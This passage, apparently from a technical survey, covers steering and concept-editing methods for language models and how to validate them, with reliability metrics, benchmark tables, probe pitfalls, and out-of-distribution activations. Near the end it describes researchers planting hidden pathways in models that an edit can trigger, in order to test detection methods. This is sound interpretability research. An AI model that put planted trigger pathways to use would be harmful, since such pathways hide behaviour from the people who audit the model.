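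In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic labels with tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They matched features to the tags and kept the 50 best matches. On several of the sites, steering with these features scored about as high as the published AxBench result for LoRA, which changes the model's weights, but lower than prompting. Prompts also scored higher on the tags than on AxBench's concepts, so the features' scores relative to LoRA are partly due to easier concepts. Better selection still seems to have helped, because the chosen features beat random ones even under their original labels.

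Combining many features can raise performance further, but it leaves a longer list to check. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, built steering vectors from groups of 100 to 1,500 features. Choosing the features that most strongly separate wanted texts from unwanted ones didn't give the best group, and replacing some of them at random sometimes gave a better one. Feature splitting may explain this, since several narrow features can share one concept while only some of them rank highly. Their method therefore adds features whose vectors resemble those of the top-ranked ones.

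On Llama 2 7B, this raised the success rate for avoiding toxic text from 80.8% to 85.3%, compared with 67.9% for contrastive activation addition (CAA). It also raised the success rate for changing sentiment from 59.7% to 62.7%, compared with 45.0% for CAA, but the text scored lower for fluency than CAA's (3.95 against 4.37). On Gemma 2 2B, CAA did slightly better on one of the three tasks.

Each of these groups of features adds up to a single fixed vector, so the edit is no more expressive than CAA. An auditor can list the features in a group, but checking every label takes substantial work when there are 100 or more and many partly overlap.

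## Testing an edit that no proof covers

Affine erasure has a theorem that covers every linear probe. Steps along a classifier's gradient, learned swaps and edits to SAE features have no such theorem, so researchers must measure what each edit did. They usually train probes to read the edited activation, and some also check whether it still resembles the activations the network normally produces, but both tests can give the wrong answer.

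### Completeness, edit selectivity and reliability

Canby and colleagues compute completeness and edit selectivity with validation probes, which they train separately from the edit. The scores use total variation distance (TV), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the probe for the target concept outputs p after the edit and the goal is p*, then

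completeness of a replacement = 1 − TV(p, p*)

completeness of a removal = 1 − [k/(k − 1)] · TV(p, p*)

For a removal, where the goal is equal probabilities for all k values, the factor k/(k − 1) stretches the score to run from 0 to 1. If the output of a probe for another concept changes from q to q′, and m is the largest shift possible from q, then

edit selectivity = 1 − TV(q, q′)/m

Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness C and edit selectivity S, or 2CS/(C + S).

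Suppose an edit should make "boy" plural in "the boy with the keys". The subject probe's probability for "plural" rises from 0.05 to 0.9, so completeness is 0.9. The probe for "keys" gives "plural" a probability of 0.8 before the edit and 0.6 after it. The distance is 0.2 and the largest possible shift is 0.8, so edit selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, 1.35/1.65, or about 0.82. Doing nothing would score 0.05 for completeness and 1 for edit selectivity, which gives a reliability of only 0.10, compared with 0.53 for an ordinary average.

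### Linear and nonlinear edits in BERT

In 2024, Canby and colleagues used these scores to compare six edits on BERT. They trained validation probes on 40% of their Wikipedia sentences, fitted the edits on another 40% and tested on the rest. At the final layer, the validation probes identified the subject's grammatical number with 99.4% accuracy and the other noun's with 88.4%.

Two of the edits remove the subject's number by projecting out directions: iterative nullspace projection (INLP) and RLACE, which finds its directions through a game between a classifier and a projection. A third, AlterRep, uses the same linear classifiers as INLP but moves the activation to the other side of each classifier's boundary. For one classifier with a weight vector w of length 1, the two edits are

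INLP: h − (w·h)w

AlterRep, towards the positive side: h − (w·h)w + α|w·h|w

Canby and colleagues class AlterRep as linear because its classifiers are linear, although its absolute value keeps it from being an affine map. The other three edits, FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, come from research on fooling image classifiers with tiny changes to a picture. Here they use the gradient of an MLP probe to change the activation until the probe predicts the new number, with each entry changing by at most a fixed amount.

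The table gives final-layer scores for each edit at its most reliable strength.

| Edit | Type | Completeness | Edit selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear replacement | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear replacement | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear replacement | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Nonlinear replacement | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
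| RLACE | Linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The nonlinear edits had an advantage in BERT's earlier layers, up to layer 9, and Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode number less linearly there. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the function class. FGSM, for instance, moves every entry of the activation up or down by the same amount, which could damage other concepts whether or not the probe is linear.

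Without an edit, BERT chose the right verb 98.62% of the time. More reliable edits generally had a larger effect on this choice. But the nonlinear edits matched AlterRep's effect only when they were stronger than their most reliable setting, and at those strengths they did more damage to the other noun's number, so a large change in output doesn't show that an edit changed only what it was meant to change.

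### Removing a value or replacing it

INLP removes a concept and AlterRep changes its value. They use the same classifiers, yet their completeness was 0.33 and 1.00, respectively. Canby and colleagues argue that the problem is the idea of removal itself. Changing singular to plural corresponds to a real sentence, with "boys" in place of "boy", but no English noun lacks number. After removal, a validation probe therefore has to judge an activation unlike any it saw in training. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, avoids this problem by testing the erasure method LEACE on disease detection, where a symptom can be absent, but not on datasets about gender or occupation, where the concept changes from one value to another.

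A low completeness score for a removal is also ambiguous. Suppose that after an edit the probe assigns probability 0.85 to "plural" for every sentence. Its output carries no information about the original grammatical number, yet completeness is only 1 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.3. Training a new probe on the edited activations would show whether any information remained. Canby and colleagues deliberately don't do this, because BERT's weights are fixed and can't adapt to the edit. That is a good reason when the goal is to explain BERT's behaviour, but if the goal is to hide a concept from people who can train new classifiers, the low scores for INLP and RLACE don't show that removal failed.

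### Results from 2026

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, applied the same three scores to Llama 3 8B and the much smaller Pythia-70M. Their own edit, HDMI, doesn't use a probe. It takes gradient steps that increase

L(h) = score of the target word − score of the original word

where the scores are the model's own, before it converts them to probabilities. The main experiments edit the final layer, where a word's score is h·γ plus a constant and γ is the vector for that word. The gradient is then the difference between the two words' vectors, whatever h is. HDMI therefore adds a fixed vector for each pair of words, which is the simplest class of edit.

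The second term of the objective matters because moving h along the target word's vector can also raise the original word's score. If the original word's vector were twice the target word's, for example, the original word's score would rise twice as fast as the target's. When Khorasani and colleagues dropped this term on Llama, completeness fell from 0.94 to 0.74.

The table shows results on the same kind of sentences about subject and verb that Canby and colleagues had used.

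| Model | Edit | Completeness | Edit selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3 8B | AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3 8B | PGD | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3 8B | FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Pythia-70M | HDMI | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-70M | FGSM | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Pythia-70M | AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

The simplest edit did best on both models, so its advantage must come from how HDMI chooses the vector. But on one CausalGym task about sentences with a displaced phrase, HDMI's reliability on Llama was 0.63, compared with 0.96 for FGSM.

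Some of the high edit selectivity scores in CausalGym are uninformative. The score measures whether a probe can still identify the most recent preposition after an edit. In four tasks, every method scored exactly 1 on both models. One of these tasks, on gender, uses sentences such as "John walked because", which contain no preposition. The probe probably had only one possible answer, so it couldn't have detected any damage.

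HDMI alone also can't show that a model uses grammatical number, because adding the vector for "are" and subtracting the vector for "is" makes "are" more likely in any model with this kind of final layer. Khorasani and colleagues judge the edits only with validation probes, so their results show what other probes detect in the edited activations.

### An edit can satisfy one probe and not another

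Using probes both to make edits and to test them is circular. A probe belongs to a function class, and Davies and Khakzar note that a linear probe can detect only what the network encodes linearly. Even two probes from the same class can read different parts of an activation.

Suppose a network stores grammatical number twice, as (−1, −1) for singular and (1, 1) for plural. A probe that reads only the first entry is always right. An edit trained to change that probe's output can turn (−1, −1) into (1, −1). The probe's output is then "plural", but a later layer that reads the second entry still gets the value for singular.

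*When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) found that language models encode syntax redundantly. It therefore trained each probe with a random part of each activation hidden, so that the probe couldn't rely on a single copy. Gradient edits through these probes typically had larger effects on the models' answers, and the effects grew as more of the activation was hidden in training.

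Training a network to hide a concept from a probe can fail to remove the concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) proves that, under certain conditions, such training moves away from a network that has removed the concept, because a slightly different network that mixes in some of the concept scores better on the combined objective.

A separate validation probe can show when an edit works only on the probe used to make it. On one task with subordinate clauses in Pythia-70M, Khorasani and colleagues found that FGSM had a completeness of 0.13, compared with almost 1 for HDMI. This may be partly because some of the probes used to make the edits were weak on this model, with an accuracy of about 70% before the researchers gave them more training data.

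The result still depends on whether the validation probe is linear or an MLP. When Canby and colleagues switched from MLP to linear validation probes, INLP and RLACE scored higher on completeness and lower on edit selectivity, because these methods' linear edits had removed more of the information a linear probe can detect than of the information an MLP can detect. The methods ranked in the same order within each layer, which is some evidence that the main comparison doesn't depend on the choice of probe.

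### What a validation probe measures

A probe can also be highly accurate while partly measuring the wrong concept. In an example from Klein's *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), the target concept T and another concept N each have the value 0 or 1. The scores T and T + 0.5N both rank every example with T = 1 above every example with T = 0, so both detect T perfectly, but the second score also changes with N.

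Klein trained 70 linear probes for each of four pairs of concepts, in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. One pair was a restaurant reviewer's opinions of the service and the food. When the two opinions agreed in 90% of the training examples, the probes for service also responded to food. Among Qwen probes with statistically equivalent accuracy, rewriting only the food opinion moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service. Such a probe would make an edit that changed only the food opinion appear to have changed much of the service opinion too.

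Training on data in which the two concepts are unrelated removed most of the systematic effect. Canby et al. and Khorasani et al. both took this precaution. It worked less well for restaurant reviews in Qwen, where a typical probe's service score still moved by about 25% of the gap, in directions that mostly cancelled out.

Researchers can also choose among equally accurate probes by testing them on examples where the two concepts disagree. For probes that distinguish surgeons from nurses in Qwen, Klein found that this reduced the response to a change of gender from 22% to 13% of the gap. Adding probes with gender projected out to the candidates reduced it to 3%. All these precautions require someone to name and label the other concept first. They can't rule out that a validation probe relies on a concept nobody thought of, or that the edit damaged such a concept.

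### Activations outside the normal range

Random-label controls, tests on unseen inputs or untrained networks, and comparison with whole-state patching don't directly test whether the network could have produced an edited activation itself, though they catch other failures. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant and colleagues prove that swapping part of one activation into another will often create an activation that the network couldn't have produced. For example, if normal activations fill a disc of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes avoids this problem.

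Some of this divergence is harmless. If W is the next weight matrix and Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v to the activation h changes nothing. Grant and colleagues stress that whether other divergence is harmful depends on the claim being made. Someone who only wants to control a model may accept an edit that activates a normally inactive pathway, even though this would invalidate a claim about how the model works.

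They illustrate the pernicious case with a network that reads a four-entry activation through three units:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network outputs "A" if the units add up to more than zero. Each class has two normal activations. To turn B into A, the edit adds the difference between the class means, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

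| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both edits give the expected answer, but the first works through unit 3, which no normal activation switches on. The second works through unit 1, which the network also uses for real examples of A.

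### Measuring and reducing divergence

Grant and colleagues measure divergence mainly with the Earth Mover's Distance, which pairs edited activations with normal ones so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. They compare the result with the distance between two sets of normal activations, since even those differ somewhat. Adding a difference of means, rebuilding activations with an SAE, and swapping with distributed alignment search (DAS) all produced distances above this baseline in Llama-based models. Another measure is the distance from an edited activation to a flat surface fitted to the nearest normal activations.

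Neither distance separates harmless from pernicious divergence, so Grant and colleagues also propose a behavioural test. It takes the part of the edited activation that lies off the flat surface, adds it to other normal activations and checks whether the output changes. They warn that the test can miss effects that appear only in contexts outside the test set.

Their proposed correction adds a term to the training of DAS. For each swap, they collect normal activations from inputs that already have the intended combination of values, and average them into a target t. If ĥ is the activation after the swap, the extra loss is

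½‖ĥ − t‖² − ½cos(ĥ, t)

This loss term rewards swaps that land close to the target and point in the same direction. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on the term reduced divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. On artificial data, training with a version of this loss instead of the usual one cut the distance along the relevant dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007. The resulting swaps also worked better on classes left out of training. However, Grant and colleagues say that less divergence doesn't guarantee that there are no hidden pathways.

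### Why closeness is not enough

In the four-entry example, only one of the two edited activations relies on the hidden unit, but measuring distance doesn't reveal which. Both are about 0.87 away from the nearest normal activation, and they are equally far from the nearest example of A.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen tested distance measures in real language models by planting hidden pathways in the models. The pathways stay inactive on every test prompt when no edit is made, so the models' answers don't change, but an edit can activate the pathways. Disabling the pathways then shows which successful edits depended on them.

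On a task of choosing "he" or "she", the nearest-neighbour and flat-surface distances did worse than guessing in all four models, with AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46. Successes through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to normal activations than genuine successes. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can trigger a pathway, while a genuine change of answer often needs a larger move.

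Training made the problem worse. When DAS trained on models with planted pathways that pushed individual units outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of its successes on this task relied mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2, a penalty on unusual activity in later layers cut the share from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when the researchers barred DAS from the directions the model really uses, at least 92% of its remaining successes relied on planted pathways, even with the penalty.

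Liu and Chen's test reruns the edited model while holding each later MLP unit within the range seen in normal runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. In the four-entry example, unit 3 would have to stay at 0, so the first edited activation would lose its whole score and the second would lose none of its own.

This test identified successes that came through unit-level pathways, with AUROC from 0.82 to 1.00. It was much weaker when each unit stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual, with AUROC from 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. A version that also restricts combinations helped in some models, but it scored 0.48 on the "he" or "she" task in Qwen, about the same as guessing. Neither version covers pathways through attention.

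In models without planted pathways, the test flagged at most 0.8% of successes from whole-state patching, mean differences or ordinary DAS. On planted pathways, the same threshold had caught 80% to 94% of unit-level cases but at most 2.6% of unusual combinations. The low rate is good evidence that these edits rarely depend on MLP units outside their normal range, but almost no evidence about whether they depend on unusual combinations. The main exception was subject-verb agreement in Qwen. When Liu and Chen barred DAS from the direction it would normally choose and from the direction of greatest variation, the test flagged 49 of its 154 successes. Because there was no planted pathway, they can't confirm that those 49 used the wrong mechanism.
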